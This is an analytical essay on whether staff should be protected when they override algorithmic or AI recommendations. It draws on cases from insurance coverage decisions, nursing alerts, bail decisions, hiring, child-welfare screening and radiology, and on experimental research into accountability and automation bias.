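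UnitedHealth denied that NaviHealth gave staff an incentive to use the tool to deny care. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that when a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at why. Even by that account, departing from the algorithm brought extra scrutiny, which is one of the drawbacks McLaughlin and Spiess had in mind.

These accounts are the most direct evidence that staff feared consequences, but they come from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. Fear was only one obstacle. Doctors employed by NaviHealth made the final decision, and case managers told Ross and Herman that these doctors refused most requests for more time. Some case managers may have stopped asking because they expected a refusal, not because they were afraid. Ross and Herman do not report how often case managers requested extensions, so outsiders cannot calculate an override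 rate or see whether it fell as the target tightened.

### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit could reveal

That information may emerge from a lawsuit. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the algorithm, nH Predict, had replaced doctors' judgement in decisions to stop paying for care. A judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and the remaining claims depend on whether it kept that promise.

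Pressure on staff is therefore relevant to the case, because UnitedHealth will find it harder to argue that case managers and doctors made the decisions if they could not depart from the algorithm without risking their jobs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who make recommendations about rehabilitation care. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records should cover about 20 months before the change. Comparing the periods before and after it could show whether discipline became harsher and whether staff then recommended fewer long stays.

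In its order, the court postponed deciding whether the algorithm made coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the tool a guide and said the lawsuit had no merit.

The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under a timetable that the magistrate judge set in May in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026). The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other patients. Both sides have until March 2027 to finish gathering factual evidence and until July to finish questioning each other's expert witnesses. Potter (2026) reported in late September, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, that the case had forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information.

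### Nurses who may override at their own risk

Melissa Beebe's account of the sepsis alert at UC Davis is a rare case of someone naming fear of discipline as the reason for a particular decision. The medical center disputes her description of its rules, but fear can change a nurse's decision even if the nurse has misunderstood the policy. In that case, a clear written promise of protection might help as much as a new law.

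One nurse's account does not show how common this is. Assembly Member Liz Ortega told Capitol Weekly that health workers who override the machine "risk retaliation", and said that such concerns had led to AB 2575, but she did not describe a case of an employer punishing someone. Fear does not always stop nurses from overriding a recommendation, since Adam Hart refused to give the fluids despite pressure from a charge nurse.

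Doctors also override many automated warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the studies it covered. Most of those alerts came from simple rules about doses and interactions, and so many were unhelpful that clinicians dismissed them routinely. Under the model, doctors who fear blame could still do this. If an alert leaves only a 2% chance of harm, doctors with thresholds of 10% and 20% will both dismiss it.

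### Polish job centres and Spanish police

Very low override rates are more suggestive of fear, but they have other explanations. In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on a questionnaire about their circumstances and readiness to work. The profile determined what help a person could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to research for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

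AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated decisions, reported three reasons: clerks lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the process was objective. Fear is therefore part of the explanation, but nobody has measured how much it contributed. The official override rate may also understate how often clerks resisted, because they could change a profile without a formal override by recording an answer differently. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

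Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers answer questions, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it, so every override was towards caution.

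A deviation penalty does not explain that figure well. An officer who raises a woman's risk level unnecessarily wastes some police time but is unlikely to face a scandal. If the officer leaves it low and she is attacked, the officer can point to the software, much as a Kentucky judge could point to the law. Being able to shift blame this way could encourage officers to accept low scores. But they may also trust the software, lack time to question it, or know that their station cannot protect more women. No published study has separated these causes.

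| Setting | How often people overrode | Evidence that fear of blame played a part |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky judges, recommended to grant lenient bail | About half the time, judging by Albright's estimates | Inferred from a rise in lenient bail when the law recommended it |
| NaviHealth case managers | Not published | Former employees describe it, and the company disputes their account |
| Nurses at UC Davis | Not published | One nurse describes it, and the medical center disputes her account |
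| Polish job centre clerks | Less than 1% | Reported as one of three reasons |
| Spanish police using VioGén | About 5% | Inferred only |
| Clinicians and drug safety alerts | 49–96% | None, and the high rate shows that any fear did not stop them |

We can't infer fear from an override rate without some idea of how often the recommendations were wrong. A clerk who changes 1% of a tool's outputs may be using perfect judgement if the tool is right 99% of the time, but if it is wrong a third of the time, something is stopping the clerk from correcting it. The Kentucky figures also show that fear can be real but far from decisive, since judges responded strongly to the recommendation and still rejected it in about half of cases.

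None of these settings closely resembles an engineer's. In hospitals and courts, unnecessary caution usually goes unnoticed or has little consequence for the person who chooses it. An engineer who shuts down a power line because of a false warning may cut off thousands of customers, and people will know who did it. The engineer could be blamed either for a needless shutdown or for ignoring a real warning, so it is less clear which way fear would push the decision.

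A direct test would be fairly simple. A hospital group could give half its wards a written promise not to discipline anyone for a good-faith override, leave the other wards under the existing policy, and compare how often nurses dismiss alarms for similar patients. It would also need to track those patients' outcomes, because a rise in overrides would show that fear had been holding nurses back, but not whether the additional overrides were right.

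## Whether overrides are right often enough to encourage

Promising nurses protection may lead them to override more often, which helps patients only if enough of the extra overrides are right. The share that must be right depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how good the tool is.

### The break-even point

Take a tool that gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A person who always followed it would make 100 errors. Someone who overrides it 100 times, and is right 40 times, removes 40 of the tool's errors but adds 60 new ones:

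100 − 40 + 60 = 120

If every error costs the same, overriding reduces the total only when more than half of the overrides are right.

Errors are seldom equally serious. Let C again be the loss from treating a patient who is well, and H the loss from missing a patient who is ill. A nurse avoids C by dismissing a false alarm but incurs H by dismissing a true one, so dismissals help on balance only if the share that are right exceeds H ÷ (C + H). When the tool gives a low rating and the nurse calls a doctor anyway, a correct override avoids H and a mistaken one incurs C, so the threshold is C ÷ (C + H). If H is four times C, the thresholds are 80% for dismissals and 20% for calls to the doctor.

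Even a nurse who dismissed every alert from Epic's first sepsis model without reading it would have been right about 88% of the time, above the 80% threshold. If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a needless treatment, the threshold rises to 91%, and the same nurse would fall below it.

A better tool doesn't change the line, but it makes the line harder to reach because there are fewer errors to find. The person in the first example rejected 40% of the tool's wrong answers and about 7% of its right ones. That shows some skill, since wrong answers were about six times as likely to be rejected as right ones. The table applies these two rates to 1,000 cases from a worse tool and 1,000 from a better one.

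| Tool's accuracy | Errors if the person always follows it | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 53 | 173 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 66 | 72 |

The person prevents 27 errors with the weakest tool, but with the strongest, the same habits produce seven times as many errors as the tool would have made alone. For overrides of the strongest tool to prevent as many errors as they cause, the person would have to be 99 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. People would probably override a very accurate tool less often, but only if they knew how accurate it was.

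### Bail judges and hiring managers

This test is hard to apply to bail decisions because courts never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended jail for those who scored 6. Judges overrode 54% of its jail recommendations and 12% of its release recommendations, or 18% overall.

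Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so they saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when released. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the court released everyone below that score. They repeated this for many scores to work out how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed at any release rate. They could then compare a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest scores. This way, judges aren't rated worse merely for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

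About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 15% of the average rate. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, though the plausible range is wide, from about 42% to 97%. Weighting offences by their cost to society barely changed the results. A more sophisticated algorithm did better than 95% of the judges.

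These percentages don't measure how often overrides were right. A judge among the 90% may have made many good overrides and still lost more through the bad ones than the good ones gained.

The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, gender and politics did not distinguish them, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. What seems to have mattered was how judges used information that the algorithm lacked:

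- Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted much.
- They were more lenient than stronger judges towards defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.
- They set money bail more often, although the report in front of them said nothing about what a defendant could afford. Stronger judges more often ordered drug treatment or supervision.
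- Weaker judges accounted for the harsher decisions that followed an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime, releasing 5.6 percentage points fewer people over the next four shifts. Stronger judges hardly changed.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to allow overrides only by the judges who are good at them. But the findings suggest that training could help by teaching judges which of the extra facts to act on.

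Managers who choose staff have done no better. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw whether each applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group, and could hire whom they liked. They found that the test lengthened the average hire's stay by about 15%, but that managers who overruled it more often than others did made worse hires from similar pools of applicants.

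One comparison comes close to testing the overrides directly. Managers sometimes passed over a top scorer for a middling one, then hired the top scorer later for another opening. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2015), the applicants who had been passed over stayed about 8% longer than the people hired ahead of them. That is about a week in jobs that typically last three months. Length of stay is also only part of what an employer wants, and recruiters could argue that their exceptions brought in more productive people.

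### When the tool's threshold or data are wrong

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, made better bail decisions than they would have by always following a risk tool. In a randomised trial, the judges saw recommendations from the widely used Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of hearings. In those 948 cases, they overrode the tool 232 times, 162 of them towards leniency. Seeing the recommendations made their decisions no more accurate. Always following them would have been worse mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A large language model tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judges.

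The two bail studies used different tools and measured different things. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as the judge did, so a tool was not penalised for having too strict a threshold. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's actual recommendations. A judge who overrides a tool because it would jail too many people therefore gets full credit under the Wisconsin method but none under the other. The Wisconsin result also treats needless bail as seriously as a release that ends in an offence, and giving the offence much more weight might change the conclusion.

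If a hospital's sepsis tool has too low an alert threshold, nurses may be right to dismiss most of its alerts even if it ranks patients by risk better than they do. Their overrides then filter out false alarms, but raising the threshold would do so more reliably.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature in *Man and Machine* and conclude that judges often override risk tools and that there is little evidence on when this helps. They also note that most courts' tools still use simple statistics rather than modern machine learning, so results from 2016 to 2020 are less dated than they would be in medicine.

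People have better grounds for overriding a tool when it has bad data and they can see better data. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Call workers used the score to help decide whether to send an investigator. A fault in the system sometimes recorded items in a family's history as zero, so the screen showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

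Among reports that the screening tool rated between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers were right. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the tool called for a mandatory investigation and declining one required a supervisor's approval. They sent 66% of the reports in that range for investigation, but only 57% of those whose true scores were below it.

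De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might do worse. The fault also corrupted information that workers could check, and such errors are easier to notice than a bad prediction from correct data. Angelova and colleagues pointed out in a 2022 draft that neither this study nor the one on hiring can measure how much overriding changes overall accuracy.

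An engineer who overrules a fault warning may be in a similar position to the hotline workers. If the warning comes from a broken sensor and the engineer can read the other instruments, the override is likely to be right. But if the software has found a pattern across thousands of correct readings, the engineer has no such advantage.

### Disagreements between doctors and current AI

Radiology provides the most direct counts, because a later test or an expert panel often settles whether the radiologist or the AI was right. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, a 2026 study, radiologists could consult an AI tool for fractures if they wished. The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 144 of 1,143 cases. The AI was right in 1,075 cases and the radiologists in 1,067, so the radiologists were right in 68 of the disagreements, or 47%.

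That average combines dismissing something the AI had marked with reporting something it had not, and the two differ greatly. Readers can separate them using the published totals, and can do the same with the totals in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 study from Singapore of doctors at three levels of experience.

| Who disagreed with the AI | Right when dismissing the AI's finding | Right when reporting what the AI had not | Right overall |
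|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, fractures | 31 of 88 (35%) | 37 of 56 (66%) | 47% |
| Consultants, mammograms | 79 of 236 (33%) | 66 of 83 (80%) | 45% |
| Senior residents, mammograms | 82 of 297 (28%) | 60 of 83 (72%) | 37% |
| Junior residents, mammograms | 181 of 683 (27%) | 97 of 155 (63%) | 33% |

Every group was usually right when it added a finding and usually wrong when it dismissed one. Because a missed cancer does more harm than a needless follow-up, dismissals have to be right well over half the time to be worthwhile, and these were not. The additions easily met that standard. Experience improved the accuracy of both, but even the consultants' dismissals were wrong too often to be worthwhile.

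The dismissals may be better in practice than these data suggest. Some of the disagreements were probably not overrides, because the radiologists could ignore the fracture tool altogether and the Singapore figures may include readings made without the AI. Most of the consultants' disagreements in Singapore (223 of 319) also involved women with cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so far more of the AI's marks would be false and doctors would more often be right to dismiss them.

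*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a 2026 study of routine practice, found that the AI and the radiologist's report differed in 546 of 650 scans. A specialist who reviewed the differences sided with the report in all but two. However, many of the differences concerned the size or position of a nodule, and the specialist was judging a colleague's opinion without checking it against a biopsy.

Another study, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. When at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances (88%). Most of the AI's errors were missed fractures. Five doctors who agree are much more reliable than one, so this rate is a poor guide to how often a single radiologist would be right when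 disagreeing with the AI.

Advice from language models is harder to score, because a treatment plan has many parts and a doctor can accept some and reject others. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors wrote plans and then revised them after reading an AI's suggestions. In cases that would normally go to a specialist, their plans followed 30% of guideline recommendations before revision and 60% after. Their revisions rarely made a plan worse. One doctor rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid drug before tests had confirmed the diagnosis, but took other advice from the same model. The study shows that doctors can use AI advice selectively, but it is small and gives no count of rejected suggestions, so it doesn't show how often the rejections were right.

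In these results, the share of disagreements in which the human was right ranges from a third to nearly all, depending on the tool, the patients and the direction of the disagreement. A legislature therefore has no general rate to rely on. A hospital would have to measure the rate for each tool, and again after each major update.

### What a count of errors leaves out

Overrides can be useful even when most of them are mistaken, because a cluster of them may reveal a fault in the AI. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* reports an independent radiologist's review of cases where an AI and the original readers had disagreed. The AI's false alarms had a few recurring causes, including blood vessels seen end-on and shadows from nipples and shoulder blades. A developer can correct errors like these, and a hospital can warn its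 staff about them in the meantime.

Developers can also train AI tools on overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes this for chronic illnesses such as heart failure, where a clinician may see recommendations for the same 200 patients every day and learn within weeks or months how they fared. Those outcomes are essential, because a developer who treated every override by doctors like Singapore's junior residents as a correction would teach the tool a mistake two times out of three.

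The strongest argument for tolerating some bad overrides is that tools occasionally fail on a large scale. If the 90% accurate tool broke down for a month and got 600 of its 1,000 cases wrong, the person who rejects 40% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones would correct 240 errors and add 27, a net reduction of 213. In a normal month, the same person adds a net 20 errors. Overriding would therefore reduce total errors if the tool broke down more often than about one month in twelve. If the errors during a breakdown were unusually harmful, overriding would be worthwhile even if breakdowns were rarer. The calculation assumes that people stay equally alert during a breakdown.

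In interviews for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (2025), heart specialists described finding serious coronary disease on scans that software had rated normal or low risk. They sent the patients for further tests, and one later had bypass surgery. These accounts do not show how often the specialists were wrong to disagree with the software.

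### Recording disagreement without acting on it

Someone who wants fewer mistaken overrides can reply that a hospital can learn from staff disagreement without letting staff act on it. The nurse could follow the recommendation and press a button marked "disagree". Analysts would still see the clusters, the developer would still get its data, and the total in the first example would stay at 100 errors instead of rising to 120.

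The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County shows why recording overrides matters. Workers compensated for many of the screening tool's faulty scores, which protected some children but didn't alert anyone to the fault. The county discovered it only some time after introducing the tool. An analyst who compared the workers' decisions with the scores might have noticed it sooner.

Recording disagreement without overriding works best when following the recommendation is safe and takes little effort. If UC Davis had logged Melissa Beebe's disagreement with the sepsis alert she followed, it would have gained a useful example, and the patient would have had only a blood test. If Adam Hart had given the fluids and noted his objection, his hospital would have learned just as much, but the patient might have been harmed. Recording disagreement also would not have helped the Allegheny families whose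 scores were too low while the fault lasted.

In some work, recording a disagreement also produces much poorer data than acting on it. If a judge notes "I would release this defendant" but orders jail, the selective labels problem remains, because no one sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could evaluate the algorithm only because judges had acted on different opinions. A court that wanted this information without giving judges general discretion to override could let the judge's view prevail in a random sample of disagreements, though many people would object to deciding anyone's liberty that way.

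A hospital can treat disagreement between a clinician and the AI as a reason for another look. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, a small 2026 study, the AI and the radiologist agreed on the stage of the cancer in 35 of 46 patients and were right in 33 of those. The researchers suggest further review or an MRI scan when the two disagree.

Whether an override needs a second opinion can depend on its direction. In the fracture study, radiologists dismissed a mark from the AI in 88 of 1,143 cases. Sending only those to a second reader would have increased the number of readings by about 8% and given the hospital a chance to catch 57 missed fractures. Radiologists who reported a fracture that the AI had not marked could have gone ahead without waiting. A nurse with a deteriorating patient, or an engineer with a live fault warning, would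 need the second opinion within minutes, so this arrangement depends on having someone available to give it.

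## Whether protection weakens the checking of AI advice

An override is worth encouraging only if the person has examined the case first. Punishing mistaken overrides gives nurses a reason to follow the software regardless of what they see, but if a hospital punishes nobody, nurses have one less reason to examine the case. How much protection affects checking depends on what motivates nurses besides fear of blame.

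### Four rules for a nurse who fears only blame

Start with a nurse who cares about nothing but blame. Let b_o be the blame for a mistaken override, b_f the blame for mistaken reliance, and q the chance that the AI is wrong. An override is a mistake only when the AI is right, so its expected blame is (1 − q) × b_o. The expected blame for following the AI is q × b_f. The nurse therefore overrides when

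q > b_o ÷ (b_o + b_f)

This works like McLaughlin and Spiess's model but leaves out the harm to the patient. If a mistaken override brings three units of blame and mistaken reliance brings one, the nurse overrides only when the AI is more than 75% likely to be wrong. Equal blame lowers the threshold to 50%. If the hospital protects overrides alone, the threshold falls to zero, and the nurse overrides every recommendation that could be wrong, which in practice means all of them. If the hospital protects both, neither choice can bring blame, so the threshold is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

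The nurse must also decide whether to examine the patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that examinations contradict 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 10 of the 80 right ones. A nurse who follows every recommendation without examining patients makes 20 errors. A nurse who acts on the examinations makes 15 errors, 5 of mistaken reliance and 10 mistaken overrides. Suppose also that the nurse dislikes the effort of 100 examinations as much as 4 units of blame.

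| Rule | Blame for a mistaken override, and for mistaken reliance | Overrides if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds | A nurse who fears only blame | A nurse who also minds each error by half a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish overrides more | 3 and 1 | 75% | Follows everything without looking (20 errors) | Follows everything without looking (20 errors) |
| Blame both equally | 1 and 1 | 50% | Examines and acts on the result (15 errors) | Examines and acts on the result (15 errors) |
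| Protect overrides alone | 0 and 1 | 0% | Overrides everything without looking (80 errors) | Examines and acts on the result (15 errors) |
| Protect both | 0 and 0 | No threshold | Has no reason to examine, or to prefer either choice | Follows everything without looking (20 errors) |

Punishing overrides heavily stops the nurse from checking, just as full protection does. When an examination contradicts the AI, the chance that the AI is wrong rises to 60% (15 of 25). That is still below the 75% at which the nurse would override, so the nurse would follow the AI anyway and the examination would be wasted effort. The argument that consequences make staff careful therefore holds only if the blame for wrongly overriding the AI and for wrongly following it is roughly in proportion to the harm, which is not the case in a hospital where only the mistaken overrides come to light.

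### Adding concern for the patient and a duty to show reasons

Real nurses care what happens to their patients, so the last column of the table assumes that the nurse minds either kind of error by half a unit. A nurse with protected overrides then no longer rejects everything, but still overrides any recommendation with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If that chance were 30%, the override would be mistaken seven times out of ten.

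If both choices are protected, a nurse who minds the two errors equally overrides when the AI is more than 50% likely to be wrong, which is the right threshold if the errors do equal harm. But the nurse still doesn't examine anyone, because preventing 5 errors is worth only 2.5 units to them and the examinations take 4 units of effort. A nurse who minded each error by a full unit would examine every patient. Protecting both choices is therefore safest where staff care a great deal about the result and checking is easy.

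Requiring people to show their reasoning can fill this gap. Suppose the hospital protects both kinds of mistake from blame, but reviews 5 of every 100 decisions at random and imposes one unit of blame for each reviewed case in which the nurse did not examine the patient. Over 100 decisions, skipping the examinations brings 5 units of blame on average, while doing them takes effort equivalent to 4 units. Even a nurse who feared only blame would examine the patients. That nurse would have no reason to act on the findings, but a slight concern for the patient would be enough, since the work of examining is already done.

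The duty fails if the nurse can make up the note. It also covers only what reviewers can see, so a nurse might measure the patient's pulse and temperature without thinking about either. Experiments can test whether people respond to having to answer for their decisions.

### Simulated flights

The early experiments used flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed buttons in response to certain events. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

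The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by gauges that the students knew to be perfectly accurate. They followed 3.92 of the six on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though they estimated that only about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. Despite these mistakes, students with the aid handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

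In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether holding people accountable for their performance would reduce these errors. Students who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were accountable for nothing or for another part of the task.

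Accountability for accuracy resembles the second row of the table. A student who wrongly followed the aid was as much at fault as one who wrongly rejected it, so following it offered no protection from blame. The result supports blaming both errors equally, but it does not show that people check more when they expect extra blame for an override.

Accountability worked less well on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar traps. Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may arise because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. Still, a pilot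 who already feels responsible has little to gain from a reminder, and the same may be true of an experienced nurse.

A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who had to answer for their performance. Accountability seems to have helped most when the aid was less reliable, which is when hospital staff most need to check an AI's advice.

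### When accountability improves thinking

In their 1999 review of the wider research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. People do so most reliably when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgement.

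Research on accountability finds that people who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift towards that view, and that people who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) applied this research to intelligence analysts. It called accountability "no panacea" and recommended carefully controlled field trials of any reform.

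An inquiry after a patient's death fails to meet several of these conditions, because the nurse has already decided, the panel knows the result, and everyone on the ward knows whether managers want staff to follow the protocol. Such an inquiry may give the next nurse a reason to follow the software but no reason to think the decision through. A colleague who asks "what did you see?" about a random selection of decisions, including ones that went well, comes much closer to Lerner and Tetlock's description.

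### Answering for the process or the outcome

If accountability can help, a hospital still has to choose whether its staff should answer for how they decide or for how the decision turns out. Laboratory research has mostly favoured the first, called process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list experiments in which people who had to explain how they decided searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less inclined to keep investing in something that was failing. One explanation is that people who know they will be safe if they follow a defensible procedure can concentrate on the task instead of worrying about the result.

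But Patil and colleagues also identify two flaws in these experiments. First, participants who had to justify their procedure usually did not know which one the researchers preferred, so they had to think of one they could defend to anyone. A nurse knows which procedure the hospital prefers because the hospital has written it down, so process accountability may lead the nurse to conform even to a bad procedure. Second, participants in the process groups often expected a personal interview, while those in the outcome groups often got only a bonus for good results. Expecting an interview may have made people feel respected, which may have improved their work.

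The type of task also matters. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people had to combine several clues into a judgement. Process accountability helped when each clue could be weighed separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Deciding whether a patient has sepsis is often closer to the second kind of task, because a fast pulse means something different in a patient who has just been walking than in one who has been asleep.

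The largest experiment supports holding people accountable for outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The volunteers could answer up to 137 questions about the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test.

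All the forecasters had the same training in good forecasting. Some then received scores for accuracy alone. Others received scores for process, based half on signs of diligence, such as how often they updated their forecasts, and half on how useful other forecasters found their explanations. A hybrid group received scores for both accuracy and process.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, then measured the accuracy of the averages with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

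| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.41 |

The researchers recruited the people behind the last figure separately and did not train them, so the comparison was less random than it appears, although training made no significant difference among forecasters held accountable for accuracy. The other three groups are properly comparable. Forecasters held accountable for process were better at one thing, writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

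The forecasting tournament is some of the best evidence for considering outcomes, but few nurses work under similar conditions. Forecasters' accuracy scores were averaged over many questions, so good and bad luck largely cancelled out. Low scorers fell in a ranking, but nobody lost a job. Forecasters also had no AI recommendations, so they could not reduce their risk of blame by deferring to one. The tournament therefore supports showing nurses the results of a hundred decisions, but offers little support for disciplining a nurse over a single decision.

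### Judges before an election

Elected judges face a much harsher form of outcome accountability. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) asked whether public scrutiny leads judges to use an algorithm better. They compared bail decisions before and after the vote by judges who faced a competitive partisan election and judges who did not.

The online appendix by Angelova and colleagues covers 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. The algorithm recommended jail in 20% of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017. These judges and the others saw similar defendants, and both groups overrode the algorithm in 23% of cases.

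Just before the election, the judges running in it became much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) hardly changed.

There was no improvement, even though the same researchers found that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. An election gives a judge no new information about a defendant. It only increases the blame for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, since needless detentions stay invisible. In the model, b_o rises and b_f stays near zero, so the threshold for an override goes up while the judge's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones stays the same.

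To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the algorithm recommends jail for 100 of 500 defendants, and 30 of those 100 would offend or miss court if released. A nervous judge who jails ten more of those 100, without getting better at choosing which ones, will detain about three who would have offended or missed court and seven who would not. Misconduct falls by about 3 cases in 500, or 0.6 percentage points, but about seven people are detained needlessly.

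A fall that small would be hard to detect with 17 judges, so the study rules out a large benefit from scrutiny more firmly than a small one. The judges also may not have been deferring to the software. A judge who wanted to look tough before an election might have jailed high-risk defendants even without a recommendation. Either way, more agreement with the algorithm brought no visible gain in safety.

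The same pattern can appear with no blame involved. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which people received AI advice in four formats. They correctly followed or correctly overrode the advice in 61.8% of trials when it was a single overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when the researchers added explanations and separate advice for each type of data. But people had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. The formats changed how often they followed the AI, and following it more often raises accuracy when it is usually right. A hospital that measured only its nurses' accuracy could therefore credit a strict policy with improving their judgement when it had only made them follow the AI more often.

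### Experiments with current AI advice

*When humans stop thinking*, by Le and Kunz, reports six experiments from 2026 that separate a duty to check AI output from rewards for good results. The 1,370 participants, including 160 service workers, dealt with output from generative AI. People with little responsibility for monitoring the output were more likely to accept false information unchecked, and complicated tasks and heavy workloads made this worse. When people also had to answer for the outcome of their work, complacency led to fewer mistakes from following the AI.

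This suggests that both kinds of accountability can help. It is also the closest evidence on what would happen if a rule led staff to believe that checking was no longer their job. But none of the six experiments tested the effect of an employer's promise not to punish workers.

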